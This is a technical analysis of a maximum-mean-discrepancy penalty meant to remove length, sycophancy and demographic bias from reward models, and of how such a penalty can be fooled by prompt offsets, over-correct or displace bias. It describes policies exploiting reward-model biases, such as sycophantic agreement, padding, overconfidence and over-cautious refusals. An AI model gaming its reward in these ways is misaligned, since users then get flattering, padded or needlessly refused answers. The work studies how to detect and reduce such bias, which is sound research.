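For demographic bias, Wang and colleagues selected 35,567 samples from HH-RLHF that contained at least one word from a list of demographic keywords. They then formed 60 bins by combining four age groups, three genders and five races. They say they grouped similar terms to stabilise training and to balance fine distinctions against the number of examples in a batch. But 60 bins still make 1,770 pairs of bins, and a batch of 128 preference pairs, as in the length experiments, would contain only about two prompts per bin.

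The keywords are a weak guide to who a text is about:

- "Old", "senior", "aged" and "elderly" indicate old age, so a question about an old car or a senior engineer can count as a text about an elderly person. "Mature" and "sophisticated" indicate middle age.
- "Black", "white" and "native" indicate race, but they also occur in "black coffee", "white wine" and "native speaker".
- "Gay", "lesbian" and "queer" stand under non-binary gender, which confuses sexual orientation with gender. A text about a gay man matches both "male" and "non-binary".
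- "Middle eastern" belongs to the white group and "Indian" to the Asian one, whatever the people concerned would say.

Many texts also fit no bin, or fit more than one. A bin requires an age, a gender and a race, so "my kid won't sleep" specifies only one of the three. The selection list also includes nationalities and religions, so a sample could qualify through "German" or "church" and specify none of the three. A question about a couple may mention both a man and a woman. The paper gives no rule for either case. Adding "not mentioned" as a value for each attribute would raise the number of combinations from 60 to 120. It is also unclear whether a keyword counts if it appears in only one response. If it does, the attribute would no longer belong to the prompt.

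Errors of this kind weaken the penalty considerably. Suppose half the texts in a racial group's bin are about colours, and the scores of those texts have the same distribution as the scores in the comparison bin. The difference between the two bins is then half what it would be with correct labels, and the squared MMD falls to a quarter. If the scores of the texts about colours have a different distribution, the penalty also pushes the reward model to ignore a difference in topic.

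Three separate penalties, one each for age, gender and race, would need only 12 bins and 19 comparisons. A text that mentions only age could also be used in the age comparison. But separate penalties can miss bias against combinations of these attributes. For example, if scores are one point too high for Black men and white women and one point too low for white men and Black women, and the four groups are equally large, the penalties for race and gender are both zero.

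### Getting enough responses into each comparison

The simplest remedy is to use fewer bins. With four equal-count length bins, each would hold 64 responses in a batch of 256, or eight on a single device. But in the exponential example, just over a quarter of the variance in length would lie inside bins, again mostly in the longest one, so it makes sense to merge the bins of shorter responses first.

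Pooling scores across devices requires almost no communication, because each response contributes a single number. The exchange must let gradients through, or each device will adjust only its own scores. Pooling may still provide too few responses when training splits a batch into micro-batches. Yang and colleagues train their reward model on eight GPUs with a batch size of 256 but a micro-batch size of 1. With those settings, a penalty computed on each micro-batch would use 16 responses even after pooling.

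Training can avoid this problem by keeping the last 50 scores from each bin and comparing new scores with them, treating the stored scores as constants. With 30 equal-count bins and batches of 256 responses, six batches are enough to fill the store. The stored scores come from slightly older versions of the model, so fewer should be kept when the model is changing quickly.

Balanced sampling determines which examples go into a batch. Veitch and colleagues discarded reviews until positive and negative ones were equally common. Doing this with many bins would waste too much data, but a batch can draw on four randomly chosen bins and leave the other comparisons to later steps. Balancing by length is harder with preference pairs, because selecting a pair for its long response also brings in the other response, which may belong to a different bin.

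For demographic attributes, Wang and colleagues also suggest, in an appendix, replacing the demographic words in a prompt with those of other groups. This fills the bins evenly and with the same questions. It also produces counterfactual pairs, so a designer who can do it well doesn't need MMD.

The remaining option is a penalty without bins, such as HSIC or the regression method of Petrulionyte and colleagues. The regression method refits its curve during training. If the curve at 600 words is above the overall average, the penalty lowers the score of every 600-word response in proportion to the gap. This works even if a batch has only one such response, because the curve at 600 words is also estimated from responses of similar length. The method needs a second model and separate data to fit it, and Petrulionyte and colleagues tested it on tabular data, not on text.

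## How the penalty can reach zero while the bias remains

The penalty compares scores given under different prompts, however the designer draws the bins. Demir and colleagues point out that those scores need not share a scale, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. The score distributions in the short and long bins can therefore match even when the reward model scores the longer answer to every question higher.

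### Two prompts, four responses

As an illustration, take four responses to two prompts, with the boundary between short and long at 200 words:

| Prompt | Length | Bin | Score | Score after lowering A by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 words | long | 3 | 1 |
| A | 300 words | long | 2 | 0 |
| B | 100 words | short | 1 | 1 |
| B | 50 words | short | 0 | 0 |

With the original scores, a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 1$ gives a squared MMD of 1.16 (the biased estimate). After the change, both bins contain a 1 and a 0, so that estimate is zero with any kernel. Label-conditional matching does not help if labellers chose the longer response each time, because both chosen responses now score 1 and both rejected ones score 0. The longer response still scores one point higher than the shorter one under each prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.313 per pair before and after the change.

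The policy does not notice the change either. The policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

and a prompt offset multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and the starting policy gives the two responses to prompt A equal probability. The trained policy then picks the longer one 88% of the time, whichever column of scores it learns from.

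The trick doesn't depend on convenient numbers. Let the length of a response be $z = m + d$, where $m$ is the typical length for its prompt and $d$ is the response's own deviation. Suppose $m$ and $d$ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the reward model can work out $m$ from the prompt. Now let the score be

$$r = \gamma z - 2\gamma m = \gamma\,(d - m)$$

Within any prompt, each extra word adds $\gamma$ points to the score. Across all responses, however, the score is independent of length because $d - m$ is independent of $d + m$. The marginal penalty is exactly zero for every value of $\gamma$ and any choice of bins, because the reward model gives lower scores to responses on prompts that call for long answers. If the variances differ, the factor 2 becomes $1 + \operatorname{Var}(d)/\operatorname{Var}(m)$.

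The Bradley-Terry loss favours this route because changing an offset leaves the loss unchanged, whereas unlearning a preference for length raises it if the labellers had that preference. How much real reward models rely on offsets to reduce the penalty is an empirical question, but one result suggests that they don't rely on them entirely. Wang and colleagues' published objective has no correction for offsets, yet when they ranked 50 responses to each prompt, reward models with higher penalty weights ranked shorter responses higher. Offsets cannot change a ranking within a prompt, so the penalty must have changed the preference for length itself to some extent.

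### Pairs that cross a bin boundary

Prompts A and B each have both responses in the same bin, so an offset shifts both by the same amount, and the one-point gap is never part of the comparison between bins. The penalty can affect the gap only through pairs whose two responses fall in different bins.

Even when a prompt's two responses fall in different length bins, offsets on other prompts can hide much of the bias. Suppose a prompt C has a 250-word response that scores 1 and a 150-word response that scores 0, while A and B keep their scores of 1 and 0. The long bin now contains 1, 0 and 1, the short bin contains 1, 0 and 0, and the squared MMD is 0.087. Lowering both of A's scores by half a point makes the two bin averages equal and cuts the squared MMD to 0.017, but the longer response still scores one point higher under all three prompts. If every prompt had one response in each bin,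 offsets could not make the averages equal in this way, because the difference between them would always be the average gap within prompts.

The share of pairs whose two responses fall in different length bins depends on the width of the bins. Suppose each bin is twice as wide as the one before it, and a boundary is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale. If one response is twice as long as the other, they always fall in different bins, unless both are in the open-ended top bin. If it is 50% longer, they fall in different bins 58% of the time, and if it is 10% longer, 14% of the time. Narrower bins separate more pairs but leave fewer responses in each bin.

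When the attribute belongs to the prompt, as with a patient's race, both answers in a pair share the same attribute value, so the penalty doesn't directly constrain which answer gets the higher reward.

### Centring within each prompt

An obvious remedy is to subtract the prompt's average score from each score before computing the penalty. By itself this does not help. In the first example the centred scores are 0.5 and −0.5 under both prompts, so the long and short bins still match. The designer also has to centre the attribute:

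$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \bar r(x), \qquad \tilde z(x,y) = z(x,y) - \bar z(x)$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ and $\bar z(x)$ are averages over the responses to prompt $x$. The bins then separate responses that are long for their prompt from those that are short for it. Both responses in the first group score 0.5 and both in the second score −0.5, so the squared MMD is 0.79 regardless of the offsets. *Reward Bias Substitution* uses the same double centring in a linear measure of how much a reward depends on an attribute, and proves that offsets do not affect the measure.

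Centring also removes some confounding. If hard questions call for both better reasoning and more words, subtracting the averages $\bar r(x)$ and $\bar z(x)$ removes that link. It does not remove confounding from causes that vary among the responses to one prompt, such as how careful the writer was.

A different length correction shows that a method can sharply reduce the correlation between score and length across pooled responses without reducing it within prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* tests a calibration method by Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve of score against length over all responses and subtracts it. The test covered five reward models, each scoring 64 responses per prompt. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and the four newer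 reward models all scored longer responses lower after the correction. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, all five scored longer responses higher after the correction.

The signs are probably opposite because prompts with long answers tend to get higher scores on AlpacaEval and lower scores on GSM8K, where hard problems need long solutions. The pooled curve mixes these differences between prompts with the effect of length, so subtracting the curve introduces them into the comparison within each prompt. Like an MMD penalty, this method aims for pooled independence. A second correction in the same experiments used a direction derived from long and short responses to the same prompt, and it moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval.

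With only two responses per prompt, the centred scores of a pair are equal in size and opposite in sign. The long-for-their-prompt and short-for-their-prompt groups therefore match only if the reward model scores the longer response lower as often as higher, and by as much. In the MultiPref comparisons discussed earlier, the markedly longer response is the preferred one 73% of the time, so a reward model that met this condition on those comparisons would contradict at least 23% of the labels. Contradicting them is the purpose of the penalty if the labels reflect a taste for padding, but it makes the reward model worse if longer answers are often better. Because the penalty needs no preference labels, a designer can sample more responses per prompt to get steadier averages, but that does not settle which case applies.

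Attributes that are constant within a prompt drop out, since $\tilde z$ is then always zero. Centring the scores but keeping the original groups can still miss the bias. Demir and colleagues describe a reward model that favours a warm tone when the prompt names one demographic group and a direct list when it names another. Suppose each prompt has one response in each style, and the favoured style scores 1 and the other 0. Both groups of prompts then have the same distribution of scores, so the penalty is zero with or without centring, while the policy learns to treat the groups differently. In their measurements, Skywork, a public reward model, scored the same response higher under prompts that named white or male people. By itself this is only an offset, but the advantage was larger for responses sampled under those prompts, and a policy can respond to that difference.

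### When the penalty goes too far

A penalty can also overcorrect, so that the reward model scores responses lower for being long or no longer distinguishes good responses from bad ones. A fixed penalty per word can cause this if it is too high. An MMD penalty is smallest when the distributions match, so increasing its weight does not push the model past that point. The MMD penalty does harm when the distributions should not match.

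In the earlier example of careful and careless writers, a reward that tracks quality perfectly averages 0.72 points more for long responses than for short ones, and a reward of the form $q + bz$ has equal averages only at $b = -0.36$. Suppose the labellers' taste for length would give $b = 0.3$ without a penalty. As the penalty weight rises, $b$ moves from 0.3 towards −0.36 and passes zero. At that point length has no effect on the score, but the averages still differ by 0.72, so the penalty is still well above zero. Any further fall in the penalty comes from scoring short responses higher than equally good long ones. Choosing the weight that brings the penalty closest to zero therefore selects a reward model that is biased against long responses.

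This also makes the ranking result of Wang and colleagues ambiguous. They interpret the higher ranks of shorter responses as reduced bias, which may well be right for moderate weights. But over-correction would also rank shorter responses higher, and average length by rank cannot show at what weight over-correction begins.

*Reward Bias Substitution* proposes a test for corrections that subtract an attribute's contribution from the score. The developer applies only a fraction of the correction and measures the true quality of the resulting policy. If some fraction improves on the uncorrected reward, the full correction was merely too large; if none does, the attribute carried real information. The equivalent test for an MMD penalty is to train reward models at several penalty weights, starting from zero, and have careful raters judge the resulting policies.

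At very high weights, the penalty can erase the signal, as it did in the MNLI experiment. The concept-bias experiments of Wang and colleagues may contain a second case. For film reviews that mention music, the label-conditional penalty cut the measured bias from 13.5 to 2.9, but sentiment accuracy on these reviews fell from 74.0% to 55.7%. A model that is close to guessing shows little bias because its predictions depend little on anything in the review.

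### Displacement to attributes nobody listed

A penalty on length leaves the reward model's other preferences in place. The policy still looks for high scores, and what it finds can change once length no longer pays. *Reward Bias Substitution* calls this reward bias substitution and works it out for a simple case, in which the attributes of the starting policy's responses are normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Measure each attribute in standard deviations, let $a$ be the reward's weight on length, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between length and some other attribute in the starting policy's responses. Removing the length term changes the trained policy's average on the other attribute by

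$$\Delta = -\frac{\rho\,a}{\beta}$$

Suppose long answers contain more hedging, so that length and expressed confidence correlate at −0.4. With $a = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, removing the reward for length raises confidence by 0.4 standard deviations. The reward model scores confidence the same way as before, but confidence rises because optimization no longer favors long answers, which contain more hedging.

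An MMD penalty can also change the weights on other attributes. Suppose labellers like both length and bullet points, each with a weight of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.7 in normally distributed data. The reward can't be independent of length if it simply drops the length term, because bullet points still carry information about length. Removing that information gives

$$r = \text{bullets} - 0.7 \times \text{length}$$

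This score is independent of length in the data, so the marginal penalty is zero. But among responses with the same number of bullet points, it favours shorter ones, and it rewards the policy for writing brief answers with many bullet points. A designer who monitors only length would see responses get shorter and might conclude that the penalty had worked.

*Reward Bias Substitution* also tests displacement in actual training. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward came from a Skywork model, minus a charge of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds for 600 steps, then tested the policies on new prompts:

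| | Untrained | No charge | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-ended accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The highest penalty made the policy's answers shorter, slightly more confident and much less accurate on open-ended factual questions, but did not reduce accuracy on multiple-choice ones. Training without a penalty caused none of these problems, so the penalty was responsible for them. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy changed its answer after the user pushed back, did not change significantly.

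The evidence that the length penalty did harm is clearer than the evidence that it shifted the bias from length to confidence. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 points at its highest setting. About 15 points of that 19-point increase came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers did not directly test whether the reward model's bias toward confidence caused the change. The accuracy figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. Ordinary training had barely lengthened the responses, so a penalty that made them much shorter than the untrained model's may also have over-corrected. A fixed per-token penalty is less precise than an MMD penalty, so the harm from an MMD penalty may differ in size.

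The policy could exploit other attributes instead. The paper cites work by Miao and colleagues in which a similar length penalty left over-cautious refusals as the remaining way to exploit the reward, although they did not compare refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty. Flattery is another possibility. In 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for model and prompt. A reward that favours brevity might therefore also favour endorsement, though this is only a correlation and the GRPO runs showed no such effect.

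Tests on a fixed set of responses cannot rule out displacement. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves this by constructing four cases that share a reward model, correction, test data and true reward, and differ only in the starting policy. The correction succeeds cleanly in the first case, succeeds but shifts another bias in the second, does harm by shifting a bias in the third, and over-corrects in the fourth. Every statistic computed on the test data is identical in all four, but the outcomes differ because they depend on how attributes correlate in the policy's own responses. The proof does not show how common such cases are. Of the 30 published bias corrections the paper surveys, none reports enough about the trained policy to distinguish these outcomes.

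### Checking a trained reward model

Each of these failures can be detected, but no single measurement detects them all. A designer can run the following checks, in order of increasing effort, on both the penalised reward model and one trained without the penalty.

1. Plot the average score by bin on held-out prompts, using narrower bins than in training. If the plot slopes although the training bins match, the penalty has fitted the training sample. If it slopes only inside a former bin, the training bins were too wide. A flat plot does not rule out prompt offsets.

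2. Compare scores within prompts. Score ten or more responses to each prompt and compute the slope of the centred scores on the centred lengths:
$$\hat\gamma = \frac{\sum \tilde r\,\tilde z}{\sum \tilde z^{2}}$$
In the example with prompts A and B, lowering A's scores cuts the ordinary slope from 0.76 to 0.09 points per 100 words, while the within-prompt slope stays at 1.2. This combination reveals offsets. Reporting the correlation as well guards against a slope that has fallen only because all the scores have shrunk.

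3. Score rewrites that differ only in $Z$, under the same prompt so that offsets cancel. This separates the effect of length from the effect of what usually comes with it. If the within-prompt slope is positive but lengthening an answer does not raise its score, the slope probably reflects quality. If shortening raises the score, the penalty has over-corrected. Look at the individual changes as well as their average, since opposite effects can cancel. For an attribute of the prompt, change the demographic word and score the same set of answers under both versions. An equal shift in all the scores is harmless to the policy, but a change in the gaps between answers is not. The double rewrites described earlier help to cancel unintended changes.

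4. Check preference accuracy and the spread of scores. Accuracy near 50%, or a spread near zero, reveals collapse. The relevant spread is the one within prompts, since large offsets can keep the overall spread wide while the gaps between answers vanish. It helps to split accuracy by whether labellers chose the longer or the shorter response. A reward model that has lost a length bias should do better on pairs with a shorter winner and somewhat worse on those with a longer one. If accuracy falls in both groups, the penalty has removed information about quality.

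5. Inspect the trained policy's outputs. A short reinforcement-learning run is best, but a cheaper substitute is best-of-$N$ selection, which samples $N$ responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Measure length, confidence, agreement with the user, formatting and refusals, and have raters or an independent judge assess quality. A change in an attribute that the penalty did not target reveals displacement, and lower quality with no such change points to over-correction. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends repeating this with at least two starting policies from different model families, since the same reward model can help one and harm another. Measurements cover only the attributes on the list, so someone should also read a sample of the outputs side by side with those of the policy trained without the penalty.

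## Measured effects on response length and sycophancy

Wang and colleagues tested the penalty's effect on length bias and sycophancy by training policies with PPO and measuring their responses. They studied length using whatever length bias ordinary preference data contained. For sycophancy, they added a phrase of agreement to the training data and counted how often the trained policy used it.

### The length experiment

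The reward models and the policies both started from a Llama-3 8B base model fine-tuned on the chosen responses from AlpacaFarm, a framework for testing methods that learn from human feedback. The reward models were then trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

Combining three bin counts with five penalty weights from 0.1 to 100 gave 15 reward models for label-conditional matching. Running PPO on each with four KL weights gave 60 policies. The plots also include marginal matching, for which the number of policies is not reported separately. The baseline was 56 policies trained on an ordinary reward model, covering the same four KL weights, two learning rates and seven values of an explicit length penalty from 0 to 0.001.

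Each policy competed against the fine-tuned starting model on $N$ test comparisons and received the score

$$\text{score} = 50 + 100\cdot\frac{n_{\text{win}} - n_{\text{lose}}}{N}$$

The paper calls this score a win rate, but it ranges from −50 to 150. A policy that wins 60% of its comparisons and loses 40% scores 70, while its usual win rate, which counts a tie as half a win, would be 60. A gap between two policies therefore looks twice as large in the paper's plots as it would with the usual win rate.

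### Scores at a given length

Both versions of the penalty did better than the baseline on a moving average of the scores. Wang and colleagues also report a better Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy beats on both score and brevity.

This is more informative than a drop in length alone, because a large enough per-word penalty could shorten responses with any reward model. Comparing policies of similar length also reduces the effect of judge bias. The paper doesn't identify the judge used in this test, but one biased toward long answers would favour both methods about equally at the same length.

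The size of the advantage is harder to assess because the results appear only as plots, with no table of lengths or scores, and each dot is a single run. The front is also sensitive to luck because it keeps only the best runs. The penalised policies came from at least 15 separately trained reward models, while the baseline seems to have used one. If chance differences in reward-model training moved the score by a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 15 equally good reward models would score about 5 points above the average one. The moving average is less affected by luck, but it depends on which settings each sweep included, even ones nobody would use in practice.

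The baseline's length penalty may also have been too weak. The paper doesn't give the penalty's unit, but if it applies per token, the largest value subtracts 0.1 points from the reward for 100 extra tokens. In the MultiPref illustration at the start, a reward model learned to add about one point for a markedly longer response. If the bonus was similar here, even the largest penalty would have offset only a small part of it, and the MMD penalty would have outperformed a baseline that barely corrected for length. A larger length penalty might have closed the gap, or it might have hurt quality, as it did in the GRPO experiment described earlier.

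### Ranking fifty responses to one prompt

Wang and colleagues also tested the reward models directly by sampling 50 responses to each prompt, ranking them by score, and averaging the length at each rank over all prompts. Reward models with higher penalty weights placed shorter responses nearer the top.

Neither prompt offsets nor shrinking all the scores can change the ranking of responses within a prompt. Best-of-50 selection would return the top-ranked response, so the plot indicates how the reward model would affect a system that picks among samples.

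However, a reward model that could no longer tell good responses from bad would also rank shorter responses higher than before. Suppose the ordinary reward model's top-ranked responses average 300 words and its bottom-ranked ones 100. If a very strong penalty makes the ranking random, both will average about 200 words, and the length bias will disappear from the plot. Preference accuracy at each penalty weight would distinguish this failure from a successful correction, but the paper doesn't report it for this experiment. If the top-ranked responses were shorter than the bottom-ranked ones, that would rule out random ranking but not over-correction.

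The test also does not show that the promoted short responses are as good as the long ones they displaced. To find out, careful raters could compare the ordinary reward model's top-ranked response with the penalised model's and say which they prefer. They would also need to check separately whether a shorter answer left out something the user needed, since a quick overall preference can favour a response for being long or for being short.

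### The sycophancy experiment

Wang and colleagues built the sycophancy data from Sharma and colleagues' question-and-answer prompts, in which the user tentatively suggests the correct answer. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response with 80% probability and to the rejected one otherwise. This gave only 1,727 examples, so they also used HH-RLHF data to fine-tune the Llama-3 8B base model.

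They then trained an ordinary reward model and one with each version of the penalty, ran PPO for two epochs, and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. The table's second column gives the share of prompts on which all 50 responses contained the phrase, averaged over three PPO runs. The other two columns are calculated from those shares.

| Reward model | Phrase in all 50 responses | Share of responses with the phrase, if all prompts are alike | Possible range for that share |
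|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% | 99.8% | 92.7–99.9% |
| Marginal matching | 62.64% | 99.1% | 62.6–99.3% |
| Label-conditional matching | 19.78% | 96.8% | 19.8–98.4% |

The reported shares may exaggerate the differences, because a single response without the phrase removes a prompt from the count. If the policy uses the phrase equally often on every prompt, a drop from 92.67% to 19.78% corresponds to a drop from 99.8% to 96.8% of responses. But the label-conditional policy might instead use the phrase in every response to a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest. The average number of responses with the phrase would show which case is closer to the truth, and the researchers must have had the samples to compute it.

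The paper also describes the measure inconsistently, first as whether the phrase appeared in "any" of the 50 responses, then as the number of prompts where all 50 contained it. The second reading is more plausible. Under the first, again assuming that the phrase is equally likely for every prompt, the ordinary reward model's policy would use it in only about 5% of its responses, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that the fine-tuned model already produces the phrase by default.

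All three percentages are consistent with a test set of 91 prompts, since they equal 253, 171 and 54 out of 273 results over three runs. The choice of prompts would then give a standard error of about 5 points for the marginal figure and 4 for the label-conditional one, so it is unlikely to explain the 43-point gap between them. Variation in training is a bigger concern, because the paper gives no spread across the three PPO runs and doesn't mention repeating the reward-model training.

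### The phrase is not sycophancy

Sycophancy is a problem when a model agrees with something false. The user is always right in this test, so dropping the phrase does not make a policy more honest. A policy that said "That's correct" instead would still get the best possible score of zero.

In each of the dataset's comparisons, only the chosen response gives the correct answer, which is always the one the user suggested. A reward model can therefore reach perfect accuracy with no knowledge of the subject by checking whether the response repeats the user's suggestion. If it learned that rule, it would favour false answers whenever users suggested them. The penalty would not discourage this, because it compares only responses with and without the phrase.

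The experiment is better described as a test of whether the penalty can remove a planted marker. The test is fairly easy because the marker is a fixed string, which a program can detect without error. Both groups also occur under every prompt, so prompt offsets cannot hide a preference for the phrase the way they can hide a preference for length.

A direct test of sycophancy would need to include wrong suggestions in the prompts and measure how often the policy accepts them. It would also need to check that the policy still accepts correct suggestions, because a reward model that penalised all agreement would pass the first test.

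### Comparison with the causal prediction

According to the earlier analysis of this dataset, label-conditional matching should work better, because the researchers placed the phrase according to which response had already won. The order of the results is consistent with this. The same analysis predicts that full marginal matching of the averages would reverse the bias and make the reward model penalise the phrase. A policy trained on such a reward should avoid the phrase, but with marginal matching, every response still contained it for 62.64% of prompts.

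In a simple model, the reversal takes very little pressure. Let the reward be $q + bs$, with $q = \pm 1$ for chosen and rejected responses and $s = \pm 1$ for responses with and without the phrase. Hold the weight on quality at 1 and use a linear kernel, so that the penalty is the squared difference in averages. Choosing $b$ to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss plus the penalty gives these values for the effect of adding the phrase, which is $2b$:

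| Penalty weight | Marginal matching | Label-conditional matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.79 | +0.79 |
| 0.1 | −0.53 | +0.14 |

Under marginal matching, the bonus changes sign at a weight of about 0.03, but under label-conditional matching it doesn't change sign at any weight. In this experiment, Wang and colleagues tried a weight of zero and weights from 0.1 to 10.

The reversal may be missing because the paper's penalty was much weaker than the one in this model. With a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is wide compared with the scores, the same $\lambda$ can have a hundredth of the effect or less. The paper doesn't report which of the eight weights produced each figure. If the two versions used different weights, the difference between 62.64% and 19.78% is partly due to penalty strength. It is also unclear how the weights were chosen. If they were the ones that gave the lowest share on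 the test prompts, the figures are somewhat optimistic.

Marginal matching may instead have shrunk the rewards, since on this dataset the full distributions match only if every response gets the same score. Smaller rewards would have kept the policy closer to the fine-tuned starting model, which had learned the phrase from the chosen responses. The policy would then keep using the phrase even if the reward model no longer rewarded it.

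The table has no row for the starting model, whose result would help decide between these explanations. A reward model that is neutral about the phrase does not push the policy to use it more or less, so success would mean staying close to the starting model's rate. Without that rate, the same figures allow opposite conclusions. If the starting model used the phrase in all 50 responses on about 20% of prompts, label-conditional matching made the reward neutral and marginal matching left some of the bias. If it did so on about 60%, marginal matching made the reward neutral and label-conditional matching pushed the policy away from the phrase. If it used the phrase independently in 80% of its responses, the rate in the chosen training examples, all 50 would contain it on only about one prompt in 70,000, and PPO would have greatly increased its use under all three reward models.

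Reporting how often the starting model uses the phrase, and plotting the phrase's frequency against the penalty weight for each version, would settle most of this. If the causal analysis is right and the scores do not collapse, marginal matching should push the frequency below the starting rate as the weight increases, while label-conditional matching should bring it to about that rate and keep it there.

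### Tests by other researchers

No one appears to have independently repeated either PPO experiment. Wang and colleagues link to AlpacaFarm's script for the fine-tuning step but not to any code for the penalty. Anyone repeating the work would have to guess the kernel, the bandwidth, the estimator and the bin boundaries.

Two other teams have reimplemented the penalty as a baseline for a competing method. Both report results only for the reward model, with no policy trained on it, and neither says whether it used marginal or label-conditional matching. Researchers usually tune a baseline less carefully than their own method, so these results are stronger evidence when the penalty beats an ordinary reward model than when it loses to the new method.

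Yang and colleagues tested the MMD penalty for length on mathematics problems, with reward models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution, so the labels did not inherently favor longer or shorter ones. The ordinary reward models still scored longer solutions lower. With the penalty, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 69.3% on problems like those in training and from 83.0% to 83.6% on five other problem sets. The ordinary model's accuracy varied by about 0.3 points between runs, so the first gain is fairly clear and the second less so. Both gains are small, but they show that the penalty need not reduce accuracy.

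The measure of length bias, the spread of average scores across length bins, is less helpful for judging the penalty. The averages still varied somewhat with the penalty in place, but harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so part of the variation may reflect difficulty. The MMD penalty also directly minimises something close to this measure.

To test sycophancy, Yang and colleagues again planted a phrase, this time in HH-RLHF dialogues and with a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B. The phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", signals willingness to help more than agreement. In training, they added it to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. In testing, they added it to 30% of each, so that it no longer predicted the label.

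| | Test data like the training data | Four other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, no planted phrase | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| Ordinary reward model, planted phrase | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| MMD penalty, planted phrase | 67.1% | 57.9% |

The penalty recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy in both columns. It improved accuracy on all six test sets behind these averages, by 0.6 to 9.0 points. This is the best outside evidence that the penalty can reduce reliance on a known phrase. Measuring accuracy also avoids the main problem with the 50-response measure, because accuracy would fall if the penalty just erased the reward model's judgement.

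Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, tested something closer to real sycophancy by including prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, so a response that repeated the user's suggestion was no longer reliably the preferred one. When the user was right, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response with 80% probability. When the user was wrong, they added it to the rejected response with 20% probability. They then varied these probabilities in the test data and recorded each reward model's worst accuracy.

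The worst accuracy, averaged over eight trials, was 54% with the MMD penalty, 47% for the ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. The penalty helped, but the result was only slightly above chance. The reward models were small networks built on BERT, which may not represent enough about the truth of an answer for any penalty to help much. But the team's own method reached 63% with the same BERT base, so the base model alone doesn't explain the low accuracy.

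Ng and colleagues chose the penalty weight that gave the best result, so their choice favours the penalty. That weight was 100, the highest of the five they tried, and a higher one might have done better. It was ten times the highest weight in Wang and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, but the two numbers are not comparable without knowing the kernel and the scale of the scores.

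## Measured effects on demographic and concept bias

In their other two experiments, Wang and colleagues applied the penalty to attributes of the prompt, namely the demographic group of a person it mentions and the topics of a review. For such attributes, the penalty does not directly constrain which of two responses scores higher, but the measured biases of the trained policies still fell in most comparisons. Some of these reductions came with a loss of accuracy, and others may be due more to a weak baseline than to the penalty.

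### How Discrim-Eval measures discrimination

For the demographic experiment, the researchers trained on 90% of the 35,567 HH-RLHF samples described earlier, sorted into 60 keyword bins. They tested the resulting policies on Discrim-Eval, a benchmark from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell et al., 2023).

Discrim-Eval contains 70 yes/no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, grant a visa or offer a job. "Yes" always favors the person. Each decision is a template with slots for an age from 20 to 100, one of three genders and one of five races. The explicit version fills the slots directly ("30-year-old white female"), which gives 9,450 questions. The implicit version states the age but replaces race and gender with a name that suggests them, such as Jalen Washington.

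The benchmark records the model's probability $p$ of answering "yes" and converts it to log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A mixed-effects regression then estimates how far each demographic attribute shifts the log odds from those of a white 60-year-old man, allowing the shift to vary between decisions. A coefficient of 0 means no average difference, while a coefficient of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%.

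Log odds help when a model is nearly certain, because a baseline of 95% leaves little room for favouritism to show up in the probability. Near-certain answers are common; *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found many when it put similar questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch. But log odds also count shifts that would change hardly any decisions. Moving from 99% to 99.5% raises the log odds by 0.70, the same as moving from 50% to 67%.

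### Which coefficients fell

| Coefficient | Starting model | Ordinary reward model | Label-conditional matching | Marginal matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit gender | 0.003 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Explicit race | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Explicit age | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Explicit average | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Implicit gender | 0.227 | 0.181 | 0.264 | 0.070 |
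| Implicit race | 0.251 | 0.230 | 0.181 | 0.213 |
| Implicit age | 0.523 | 0.261 | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| Implicit average | 0.334 | 0.224 | 0.158 | 0.107 |

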